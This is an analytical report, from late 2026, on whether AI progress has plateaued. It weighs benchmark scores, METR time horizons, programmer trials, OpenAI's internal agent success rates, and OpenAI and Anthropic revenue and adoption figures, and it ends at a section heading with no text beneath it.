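FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch's set of research-level mathematics problems. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the 50 problems. The Chinese technology outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and that Epoch then declared the tier saturated.

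The two scores come from different sets of problems, because in June 2026 Epoch published a corrected version with 43 problems in Tier 4 after finding errors in 42 percent of the problems across all tiers of FrontierMath. Some of the early failures may therefore have been correct answers that Epoch marked as wrong. But even if errors had made 42 percent of the original Tier 4 problems unsolvable, a model that could solve all the others would have scored 58 percent, not 5, so most of the rise must be real.

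ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, scored the best model at 0.5 percent when it released the test in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in September.

On the same day, Astra also scored 99.9 percent with a different harness, the software that connects a model to a test and manages what it can remember. OpenAI had designed some of that harness's features for managing long sessions. The foundation treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with other models. Comparing March's 0.5 percent with September's 99.9 percent credits the model with the whole gain, when some of it came from the harness. The difference may not matter to a customer who can use the same software, but judging whether the models have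 plateaued requires comparing them with the same harness.

### The OECD's stall scenario after one year

AI has passed the four-hour ceiling that the OECD's Progress Stalls scenario sets for 2030 on software tasks at 50 percent success, though METR's intervals leave some doubt about when. METR estimated a horizon of about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, but the interval ran from 2 to 20 hours, so that estimate alone does not show that AI had passed four hours. The interval for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, starts at five hours. The OECD published its paper that same month, using evidence up to October 2025.

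The success rate also matters. At 80 percent, METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 was about one hour, far below four hours. Someone who compared the OECD's figure with METR's 80 percent series would wrongly conclude that AI was still far from the ceiling.

The scenario also covers vision, social interaction and robots, so passing its software figure does not refute the rest of it. Hobbs and colleagues report that AI can also do longer tasks than before in vision-guided computer use, video interpretation and handling simulated objects. METR found similar exponential trends outside software, but at very different levels, and expects time horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. AI could therefore be well above the scenario's ceiling in programming but below it in tasks that require seeing and handling objects.

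Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports newer results for Claude Fable 5.2. The model scored 64.9 percent on RoboDojo, a benchmark with a simulated two-armed robot, compared with 27.6 percent for Fable 5.1, which Anthropic had released in September. On FrontierSWE v2, a programming benchmark, the score rose from 56.3 to 69.9 percent. The robot result is weaker evidence against the OECD scenario than METR's software results, because a simulation leaves out much of what makes physical work hard, such as worn parts and slippery objects. It does show that the recent gains were not confined to code and mathematics.

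### How tests hide progress or invent it

Saturation is the most common reason a test shows a plateau that isn't there. An analysis of 60 language-model benchmarks found that nearly half were saturated, and that older ones were more likely to be. Benchmarks put together by experts lasted longer, but whether the test data were public made no difference. This is a little surprising, because models could learn the answers to a public test and so master it faster.

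Someone who chose a benchmark at random to check for a plateau would have nearly an even chance of picking one that could no longer show much improvement. The odds may be worse in practice, because people tend to choose famous benchmarks, which are often older.

Faulty tests can make a model look more or less capable than it is. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 programming problems from real projects, and a solution counts as correct if it passes automatic checks. In February 2026, OpenAI audited the 138 problems that models most often failed. At least 59.4 percent of them, about 82 problems or 16 percent of the benchmark, had checks that reject correct solutions. A model that wrote correct code for every problem could therefore have scored far below 100 percent, and its developers might have concluded that their method had reached its limit.

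Leading models had also seen some of the problems in training, which raises their scores. On average, this partly offsets the effect of the faulty checks, but we don't know by how much, so neither a rise nor a plateau on this benchmark is strong evidence about whether capability is still rising. A near-perfect score is particularly suspicious, because a model may have passed the faulty checks by remembering the solution they were written for.

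Code that passes the checks may also not be good enough for the people who would have to use it. *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), a news summary, reports that software maintainers rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed SWE-bench's checks, because they were of poor quality or broke the project's conventions. METR likewise found that performance is substantially lower when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

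Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that METR's measure is almost no evidence of whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. METR's tasks rarely penalize mistakes, seldom involve scarce resources, and never require a model to work with or against other agents. Witkin also objects that METR based its human completion times on a very small and unrepresentative group.

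These are good reasons not to read a 12-hour horizon as 12 hours of a professional's work, which METR itself advises against. They are weaker reasons to doubt that the models improved, because models have taken the same kind of test each year and now solve problems that their predecessors could not. A more serious problem is that benchmarks could hide a stall. Developers can use reinforcement learning most easily on tasks where a computer can check the answer, and these tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. If progress on everything else stopped, the best-known charts could keep rising for quite some time. Tests that use paid work partly address this. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that neither of the two models at the top of Epoch's index met the standard that Epoch expects of its own employees.

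### How long a plateau could go unseen

The uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview suggests that a plateau could last for months before it showed on METR's chart. The interval for the model's time horizon runs from 8.5 to 55 hours, a factor of about 6.5, or 2.7 doublings. If the time horizon doubles every four months, that interval covers about 11 months of progress. The model's true level could be where the trend would have put the best models several months earlier or later.

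Suppose METR tests a second model some months later, with an equally wide interval, to see whether capability has risen. If these are 95 percent intervals and roughly symmetrical on a scale of doublings, the standard error for each model is 2.7 / (2 × 1.96), or about 0.69 doublings. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 times as large, or about 0.97 doublings. METR would then need to see a gain of about 1.9 doublings to rule out a plateau at the usual 95 percent level. At the recent pace, that takes between seven and eight months. Until then, METR could not reliably distinguish a plateau from normal progress.

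Epoch's index has the same problem to a lesser degree. Its 90 percent interval for OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, was about 3 points wide, which is less than three months of progress at 14 points a year. For Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released that November, it was almost 7 points wide, or about six months of progress.

This calculation is probably too pessimistic, because the errors are not really independent. If METR has overestimated how long people need for a task, the same error affects every model that attempts it, so much of the error cancels out when METR compares two models. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous author, supports this. Plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

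The author could not test for one other possible bias, that METR's strongest contractors took on the hardest tasks. If they did, those tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical professional, and METR would be understating growth at the top end, where a plateau would first appear.

Testing more models also makes a plateau easier to detect. A flat result from one new model means little, but if four or five leading models from different companies all scored about the same over a year, that would be hard to explain as noise. Such a pattern would take longer to emerge because METR does not test every important release. Its page had no time horizons for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7 months after they came out. If the tasks are long enough for the best models to fail, a year should be enough to detect a plateau in programming. It could take considerably longer in work that depends on judgement,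 where METR has only begun to collect results.

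## Have AI systems become more useful for real work?

An AI system can score higher on benchmarks without becoming more useful, because tests leave out much of what makes work hard. Lee points out that workplace tasks are often connected to other tasks, involve other people and change along the way, and that colleagues may disagree about whether the result is good. Evidence from paid work still suggests that AI has become considerably more useful since 2024, especially for programming and office documents. But this evidence is thinner than the evidence on capability, and much of it comes from companies that sell the models.

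### The complaint about the models of 2025

Marcus raised the objection in an interview with Cal Newport, a computer scientist who was writing *What if A.I. Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?* for The New Yorker. The article came out in August 2025, a few days after the launch of GPT-5. Newport's companion piece on his own website, *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, quotes Marcus as saying that he didn't hear many companies call 2025's models "a lot more useful to them than 2024 models". Marcus accepted that the newer models did better on benchmarks.

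Newport argues that the shift from pretraining to later training brought gains on particular tasks instead of on everything at once. If so, a firm whose work didn't involve those tasks would have noticed little improvement.

This is plausible, but Marcus was reporting what he had heard, and what people say depends on which models they use. One academic who commented under Newport's piece found ChatGPT terrible at specialist work, but their employer provided only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, neither of which is a reasoning model. Another reader used newer reasoning models and reported large gains. Two comments prove nothing about companies in general, but they show how someone could sincerely report that AI hadn't improved without having used the newer models.

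A better test is to have the same people compare an old model with a new one. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes such a poll of OpenAI's researchers. Of the 28 who answered, 27 said they would rather work with the newest internal model than with a 2024 model and a mid-career human engineer together. If they are right, two years of progress in the models is worth more to them than an extra engineer. But the researchers build these models, the choice was hypothetical, and programmers have previously misjudged how much AI helps them.

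### Two tests built from paid work

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tested models in *GDPval* on work from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy. They asked professionals with an average of 14 years' experience to write tasks based on their own jobs, each with a request, any files needed and a finished product. The finished products include spreadsheets, slide decks and engineering drawings, and take an expert about seven hours on average to make.

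For 220 of the 1,320 tasks, other experts in the same occupation compared the model's work with the professional's without knowing which was which. A single comparison took more than an hour. Graders rated the work of the top model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6 percent of comparisons. The test is more credible because a rival's model won. However, the blinding was imperfect because models have recognisable habits, and Grok occasionally identified itself by name. Two human graders also agreed only 71 percent of the time.

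Patwardhan and colleagues also compared successive models on GDPval and found that OpenAI's best models had improved roughly linearly. OpenAI's launch announcements reported further gains, from 38.8 percent for GPT-5 to 70.9 percent for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83 percent for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. These scores are hard to reconcile with Marcus's complaint if it is applied to the period after he made it. However, OpenAI designed the test and reported the scores itself, and because the 220 tasks are public, developers may have learned to produce work that this kind of grader prefers.

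AI systems did far worse on a second test. For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents whole projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animations, architectural designs and video games. Human evaluators judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent, Manus, met that standard on only 2.5 percent of projects.

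Project length explains a good part of the gap between 47.6 and 2.5 percent. The freelancers needed about 29 hours per project on average, roughly four times as long as a GDPval task takes. Suppose a project has four parts, each as hard as a GDPval task, and the client rejects the whole project if any part is substandard. If the parts succeed independently, the chance of an acceptable project is 0.476⁴, or about 5 percent. With five parts it is 2.4 percent. The close match is partly luck, since an agent that is good at one part of a project is probably good at the others too, which should make the chance of an acceptable project higher than this calculation gives.

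The kinds of work also differ. Many of the freelance projects require an agent to produce and inspect video, sound or three-dimensional models, while GDPval focuses more on documents. GDPval's instructions also contain everything the worker needs to know. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that people often have to work out what a task requires, and they found that models did worse when given less context. GDPval also excludes work that depends on unwritten knowledge, a firm's own software or conversations with other people.

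A consultant who can specify a piece of work, check it and fit it into a larger project may save a lot of time with a model that succeeds on half its attempts. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated that OpenAI's models could save experts time and money even if the experts reviewed every attempt and did the task themselves when the model failed. But in 2025 a client who wanted to replace the freelancer would have received acceptable work only one time in 40.

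GDPval scores have clearly risen. The Remote Labor Index is better evidence of how far AI had to go in 2025 than of how fast it is improving, because a pass rate near zero can hide a lot of improvement. An agent that used to produce a corrupt file and now produces a nearly acceptable animation still fails. When evaluators compared the agents' work directly, newer models generally did better than older ones, even though almost all of them failed almost every project.

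### What trials with programmers show

Randomised trials measure how access to AI changes people's work. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2024) combines the largest trials of programmers, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Developers given access to GitHub Copilot, which at the time mainly suggested code as a programmer typed, completed 26 percent more tasks than those without it, and less experienced developers gained more. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95 percent interval from about 6 to 46 percent, and the number of completed tasks does not measure the code's quality.

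The 19 percent slowdown mentioned earlier comes from METR's 2025 trial of experienced developers, by Becker, Rush and colleagues. In the trial, 16 developers worked on 246 tasks, each randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI. The developers expected AI to save them 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20 percent. Their misjudgment is the main reason to be careful with user surveys, including the one at OpenAI.

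The earlier trial found that AI helped programmers and the later one found that it hindered them, but this doesn't show that AI became less useful, because the trials differ in the people, the tasks and the outcome they measure. Each trial also compares AI with no AI, which measures how useful a tool is at one moment. To measure improvement, researchers would have to repeat the same trial with newer tools while changing as little else as possible.

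METR tried to do this from August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the first trial finished tasks in 18 percent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more. Newly recruited developers took 4 percent less time, with an interval from 15 percent less to 9 percent more. Taken at face value, the first group went from taking 1.19 times as long with AI as without it to taking 0.82 times as long, a reduction of about 31 percent. Neither new estimate rules out that AI made no difference.

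The follow-up probably understates the benefit because some developers refused to join rather than do half their tasks without AI, and others held back tasks that they especially wanted to use it for. This left the people and tasks for which AI mattered least. METR considered the problem serious enough to change the design of the experiment. Together with the improvement in measured times, the developers' reluctance to work without AI suggests that AI programming tools became more useful during 2025, although the first trial showed that such reluctance doesn't prove a tool saves time.

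### A time horizon that barely moved

The best evidence that usefulness has stayed flat comes from OpenAI's own work. In September 2026 the company published charts of how often agents succeeded at tasks its researchers had given them at work. An AI classifier judged whether each task had succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026) used the data to estimate the agents' 80 percent time horizon, the length of task at which they succeed 80 percent of the time, and found that it stayed near 15 minutes from January to July. The best models' scores on METR's and Epoch's measures rose quickly over the same months. If Naam is right, OpenAI's researchers could not trust agents with longer tasks in July than in January.

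OpenAI instead concluded from its data that success rates had generally increased across several ranges of task length. Both conclusions can be correct. If the curve relating success to task length becomes flatter, success on long tasks can rise a great deal while the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time hardly changes.

OpenAI's November figures suggest that this is roughly what happened. While success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled from 23 to 46 percent, success on tasks of four to eight hours rose from 13 to 35 percent. Fitting METR's curve to the midpoints of these two ranges on a logarithmic scale gives these values:

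| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steepness (β) | 1.00 | 0.66 |
| 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 50 percent horizon grew 2.6-fold in seven months, while the 80 percent horizon grew by less than a third. The calculation is rough because it extends a curve drawn through two points to tasks much shorter than any in the data, so the last row could easily be off by a factor of two. But it shows that success on longer work can double while the 80 percent horizon stays nearly flat.

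The horizon that matters to a user depends on how much it costs to check the work. Take a six-hour task that a person would do for $600. Delegating it to an agent pays off if running the agent and checking its work cost less than $600 times the chance of success. That limit rose from $78 in March, when the success rate was 13 percent, to $210 in October, when it was 35 percent, so many more tasks became worth delegating. Users gained much less if they could not check the work cheaply or if a missed error would be expensive.

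In his November article on METR-based forecasts, Naam writes that OpenAI's 80 percent horizon grew from June to October, though far more slowly than forecast. He compares it, and a similar figure from Google, with an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best models, obtained by converting their scores on Epoch's index into METR's time horizons. That estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. OpenAI's 12 minutes doesn't show a decline from the earlier 15, because the September data included successes in which a researcher had stepped in to help, among them more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

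The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The 26.7-hour figure is an indirect estimate, beyond the range that METR's earlier tasks could measure reliably. Some of the tasks researchers give agents may also be impossible, an objection Naam discusses in an addendum. If 10 percent of requests are impossible, an agent has to succeed at 89 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, and if 20 percent are impossible, it has to succeed at all the others. Benchmark designers remove impossible tasks when they find them, so an agent's 80 percent horizon should be shorter on real requests than on a benchmark, even if it is equally capable in both settings.

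Naam disputes the idea that AI will soon improve itself at an explosive rate, but he doesn't argue that it has stopped becoming more useful. In September he wrote that he expected progress to be extremely rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* contrasts his argument with METR's report on Anthropic. METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 percent of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress. If so, Claude has become much more useful for at least one kind of paid work, AI research at Anthropic. But outsiders cannot check this guess, and it deserves less weight than OpenAI's published success rates.

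### Uneven gains across kinds of work

Even within one company, agents are far more useful for some kinds of work than others. The table combines the November success rates that OpenAI highlights with others from the same report, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*. Some categories are broader than others and may overlap.

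| Kind of work at OpenAI | Tasks that agents completed on their own |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and testing models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve finished models | 25% |

These differences make the overall trend harder to interpret, because the average can rise just because researchers change what they delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79 percent of monitoring tasks and 25 percent of coding tasks. If monitoring grows from a tenth of all tasks to four tenths, the average rises from 30 to 47 percent without any improvement in the agents. OpenAI warned that a change in the mix of tasks may account for some of its reported gain. It had also found in September that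 monitoring and technical help, the two kinds of work at the top of the table, were among the uses that had grown most since January.

But researchers were also delegating more long and high-level tasks, which should lower the success rate. It therefore isn't clear whether the doubling from 23 to 46 percent overstates or understates the agents' improvement. Tracking the success rate separately for each kind of work would resolve much of this uncertainty and show whether the weakest areas are catching up.

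Researchers' behaviour provides some evidence that does not depend on the classifier. Several teams at OpenAI used to hold office hours to help colleagues with failing experiments. OpenAI reports that attendance declined during 2026 and that one team stopped holding them. Posts in one of the main technical support channels also fell, and the company found no sign that the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people. Researchers who stop asking colleagues for help have presumably found something that works at least as well or is much quicker. This fits the high success rate for technical questions, though OpenAI chose which examples to publish.

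The usual explanation for the unevenness is that reinforcement learning depends on checkable results. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example of work where success is hard to define or slow to confirm. This explanation fits the weak results on METR's judgement tasks, but not the whole table. OpenAI's agents do worst at writing programs that serve models, even though one can check whether such a program works and measure its speed. This is possibly because the code has to fit into a large system with many unwritten rules. The developers whom AI slowed down in METR's first trial were working on code of that kind.

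Checking an agent's work also takes more effort than its success rate suggests. TechRadar reports that work agents present as finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. Some researchers told OpenAI that agents produce "AI slop", which the researchers have to review closely before using it in a larger experiment. A more capable agent's work could take these users longer to check if its mistakes become rarer but harder to find.

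AI has been least useful for coming up with the main ideas, but there are signs that this is changing. According to Infobae, OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex, the company's programming agent. One said that the main idea was his own but began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in later training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas behind both models. These are a few employees' recollections of their own work, and people do not always remember correctly where an idea came from.

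## How much more value are people and firms getting from AI?

Customers are spending far more on AI than they did a year ago. OpenAI and Anthropic together took in about $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026, between five and six times as much as in the same quarter of 2025. There is much less evidence that the firms buying AI produce or earn more as a result. Revenue is also an awkward measure of value, because it measures what users pay for AI, and they gain only what AI saves them beyond that.

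### What OpenAI and Anthropic earn

AI companies usually publicise their annualised revenue, or run rate, instead of what they earned over the past year. They typically calculate it by multiplying the latest month's revenue by 12, according to Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI. The result is more up to date than a yearly total, but one unusually good month can inflate it. OpenAI instead adds revenue from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of recent usage, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal report reprinted by Hindustan Times. Run rates are therefore better for following one company over time than for comparing companies.

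| Date | Company | Annualised revenue | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | Anthropic | About $1 billion | Company |
| August 2025 | Anthropic | Over $5 billion | Company |
| End of 2025 | Anthropic | About $9 billion | Company |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Over $30 billion | Company |
| May 2026 | Anthropic | Over $47 billion | Company |
| End of September 2026 | Anthropic | About $71 billion | Company, in its share prospectus |
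| End of October 2026 | Anthropic | About $81 billion | Company, in its share prospectus |
| End of September 2026 | OpenAI | Close to $50 billion | Finance chief, in an interview |
| End of November 2026 | OpenAI | About $50 billion | Unnamed sources |

Anthropic (2025) gave the first two figures when it raised money, and Willison collected the next three from later announcements. The prospectus figures, reported in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*, are the most reliable in the table because a company can be sued for misleading investors in a prospectus. The prospectus also gives actual revenue, which Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026) lists as $386 million for 2024, $4.59 billion for 2025 and $16.29 billion for the first half of 2026. Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion* reports third-quarter revenue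 of $16.96 billion.

OpenAI is still private, so less is known about its finances. In late September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, cited unnamed sources who said its annualised revenue was nearing $70 billion. The true figure was about $50 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) explains that investors had used Anthropic's method to estimate OpenAI's August revenue at $40 billion, then added the 70 percent growth that OpenAI later reported to them. If revenue grew 70 percent to reach $50 billion, the starting figure was about $29 billion by OpenAI's own method. Comparing the uncorrected September figure with the November one would make it look as if OpenAI had lost more than a quarter of its revenue in two months.

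Unnamed sources told the Journal that OpenAI's annualised revenue was flat in October and November and ended nearly 20 percent below the company's internal forecast. They largely blamed the weak debut of GPT-6.2. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, adds that several early testers publicly disliked the model. One of them preferred Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for programming, though he praised GPT-6.2's ability to operate a computer. GPT-6.2 Astra is one of the two models at the top of Epoch's index, so measured capability rose here without customers paying more for it.

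The market as a whole has not stalled. Anthropic's annualised revenue rose by $10 billion in October, and Forlini reports that Google's newest model was also gaining market share. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) describes the reverse a few months earlier, in the third quarter, when OpenAI regained momentum with new models and aggressive price cuts while Anthropic's quarterly growth fell from more than 140 percent to about 47 percent. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, on the blog thezvi, attributes Anthropic's slowdown to a period when the practical quality of its models compared poorly with that of its rivals'. A single company's revenue can stall just because a competitor has released something better.

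### How many people and firms use AI

OpenAI told investors in November that about 100 million people pay for ChatGPT, or 8.5 percent of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026). That implies about 1.2 billion weekly users. Someone who asks for one recipe a week counts the same as someone who works with ChatGPT all day, so the number of weekly users shows how widely people use AI but is a poor measure of what they gain from it.

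The best source on American firms is a survey by the US Census Bureau. According to *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), the bureau surveys 200,000 businesses from a panel of 1.2 million every two weeks, so each business answers once every twelve weeks. Until late 2025, the bureau asked whether a firm used AI in producing goods or services. In November 2025 it broadened the question to cover any business function, which added uses such as accounting and marketing.

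The results before and after the change in the question's wording are not comparable, and joining them would make the new wording look like a sudden boom in AI use. Under the old question, between 7 and 13 percent of firms used AI in September 2025, depending on their size. Under the new question, the share by October 2026 was 40.7 percent among firms with at least 250 employees and 23.8 percent among those with 20 to 49.

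In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the old series that appeared to show large companies cutting back on AI. The dip may have been real, but it did not last. When Willison updated the chart a year later, use had risen steadily in every size group since the new series began.

*Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the same survey by the consultancy Kent Applied, puts the share of all US businesses using AI at 17.3 percent in early November 2025 and 24.6 percent at the end of September 2026. The chart starts a new line where the bureau reworded its question, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable. But they are consistent with *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future*, an August 2026 article by the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, which reports a rise from 18 to 22 percent in eight months with the question unchanged.

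Other surveys have found much higher rates of AI use. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of their firms actively used AI. In a Goldman Sachs survey of 2,473 small-business owners, 86 percent used AI, up from 56 percent in 2024 (Tribune, *AI adoption among US small businesses reaches 86 pc*, 2026). But everyone in that sample had been through a Goldman Sachs training programme, so they were probably keener than most owners to try new tools, and only 15 percent had fully integrated AI into their core operations. The Census Bureau's series is the safest guide to change over time, because it has a very large sample and repeats the same question every two weeks.

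### Are more customers paying, or are the same customers paying more?

Spending grows when more customers buy AI or when each customer buys more of it:

growth in spending = growth in number of customers × growth in spending per customer

Anthropic's annualised revenue rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $47 billion in May 2026, a factor of about 5.2. The Minneapolis Fed's figures imply that the number of US firms using AI grew by a factor of about 1.2 in eight months. If Anthropic's customer count had grown by the same factor, the average customer would have been spending about 4.3 times as much by May.

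That calculation compares one company's worldwide sales, including sales to individuals, with all kinds of AI use by American firms. Anthropic's sales could also have risen because customers left OpenAI, but adding the two companies' sales together removes this second problem. Going by the growth rates in the press reports, OpenAI's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 was about $3.4 billion and Anthropic's about $1.4 billion, or $4.8 billion together. A year later the total was $27 billion, 5.6 times as much. The share of US firms using AI rose by a factor of 1.4 over roughly the same period, so spending per customer would have risen about fourfold. Anthropic's revenue rose twelvefold, and its share of the total went from 29 to 63 percent. Much of its growth therefore came from gaining on OpenAI, but most of the growth in combined revenue still looks like heavier use.

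Anthropic's prospectus offers more direct evidence, reporting a net revenue retention rate of about 900 percent. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) explains that a group of customers who spent $100 a year earlier now spends $900, even after subtracting those who left or cut back. If that rate applies to all customers and to the third quarter, people and firms who were already buying Claude a year earlier account for about three-quarters of Anthropic's current revenue, and new customers account for the rest. The share is less certain if Anthropic calculated the rate for businesses alone.

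A small number of firms do most of the buying. Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over twelve months, compared with more than 950 a year earlier. According to Sacra, a research company, these customers supplied $26.1 billion, or 74 percent of its revenue, an average of about $2.2 million each. The other 26 percent came from some 40 million smaller customers. Some of the increase in large customers may come from existing customers spending more, since a firm that goes from $50,000 to $150,000 joins the group without being a new customer.

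A firm's AI use can also grow because more of its employees use it. The Census Bureau counts a company as an AI user whether one employee uses AI or all of them do. When a bank with ten users gives Claude to a thousand more, the bureau's figure stays the same and Anthropic's revenue rises. AI then does a larger share of the bank's tasks, but the saving on each task may be no larger.

### Why higher spending does not prove that AI is better

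Spending per customer can rise without AI becoming more useful. AI agents, which work through a task in many steps, use far more tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) than chatbots do. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from charging by usage, and an analyst in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* points out that more tokens per task means more revenue for the company. Suppose a customer switches from a chatbot that drafts a report for $0.50 to an agent that drafts an equally good one for $10. Anthropic earns 20 times as much, and the customer is $9.50 worse off. Few customers would keep doing this knowingly, but many do not know what each task costs them or how good the cheaper draft would have been.

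Some of the money also comes from budgets for experiments. A board may tell its managers to spend on AI because competitors do, and the company may not find out for a year or more whether this was worthwhile. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reports that the consultancy Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies about their AI investments and concluded that "the value didn't arrive". In June, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called companies' worries about cost the fairest criticism of AI so far. Anthropic's annualised revenue has since risen by more than $30 billion, so any backlash has been too small to stop the growth.

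Another part of Anthropic's revenue has little to do with ordinary work. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports the company's estimate that 5 to 7 percent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. That is roughly $2 billion of the $33 billion in revenue over nine months. These customers probably include other AI developers who train their own models on Claude's answers.

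Revenue can also understate improvement. OpenAI cut its prices in 2026, and when a customer gets the same work done for half the price, the customer benefits but OpenAI's revenue from that work falls. Use could therefore have risen in October and November while revenue stayed flat. Investors are also covering part of OpenAI's costs for now. PYMNTS reports that OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter on revenue of $10 billion, though part of such a loss comes from developing future models rather than serving current ones.

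Customers respond quickly to changes in quality, which is the best sign in these figures that quality matters to them. OpenAI's sales surged after GPT-6 came out in September and levelled off when GPT-6.2 disappointed its users, while Anthropic's growth slowed during the months when its models compared badly with its rivals'. This suggests that many customers notice which model does their work better, since buyers who were only following fashion would have less reason to react to differences between releases. But these sales figures don't measure how much better the best model is than last year's.

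### From more activity to more output

AI's effects appear smaller the further they are measured from its purchase. Programming is the clearest example. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, as the business school MIT Sloan reported in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise to match.

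A bottleneck could produce the first of these gaps. Suppose a software release takes 100 hours: 35 for writing code and 65 for deciding what to build, reviewing the code, testing it and fixing what goes wrong. If AI increases coding speed by 180 percent, to 2.8 times the original, the 35 hours shrink to 12.5. The release now takes 77.5 hours, so the same team can produce 29 percent more releases. The 35 hours are an assumption chosen to come close to the measured 30 percent, but many teams do spend more time on other work than on writing code.

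Suppose the next generation of AI doubles the coding speed again. Writing the code takes 6.25 hours instead of 12.5 and the release takes 71.25, so releases rise by only another 9 percent. Even if coding took no time, the team's output could never be more than 54 percent above its original level. An observer who looked only at releases would see the gains fade while the tool kept improving as fast as before. Output would start to grow quickly again if AI also became good at reviewing and testing, or if the firm reorganised this work. Output could fall if reviewers had to check more code of lower quality.

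Limited demand is a more likely explanation for the missing downloads. Phone users do not need 30 percent more apps just because developers have released them, so the new apps mostly compete with existing ones for the same people. But downloads are a poor measure of some kinds of value. They don't count programs that a company writes for its own staff, or improvements, even large ones, to apps people already have.

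Profits show a similar gap. McKinsey reported in *The state of AI in 2026* that 40 percent of companies with more than $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms that saw any effect of AI on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. That figure doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it would have stayed the same even if every one of those firms had doubled its gain from AI. Competition can also keep profits flat while the value of AI grows, because firms that all save money with the same tool may have to pass the savings on to customers.

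Small businesses report more benefit. In the Goldman Sachs survey, 93 percent of the owners who used AI said it had helped their business, and 74 percent named efficiency and time savings as a major benefit. If an owner uses AI to save three hours a week and spends them at home, the gain is real but does not appear in the company's accounts. Such answers should not be relied on heavily, though, because the programmers discussed earlier thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

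### Why productivity figures have barely moved

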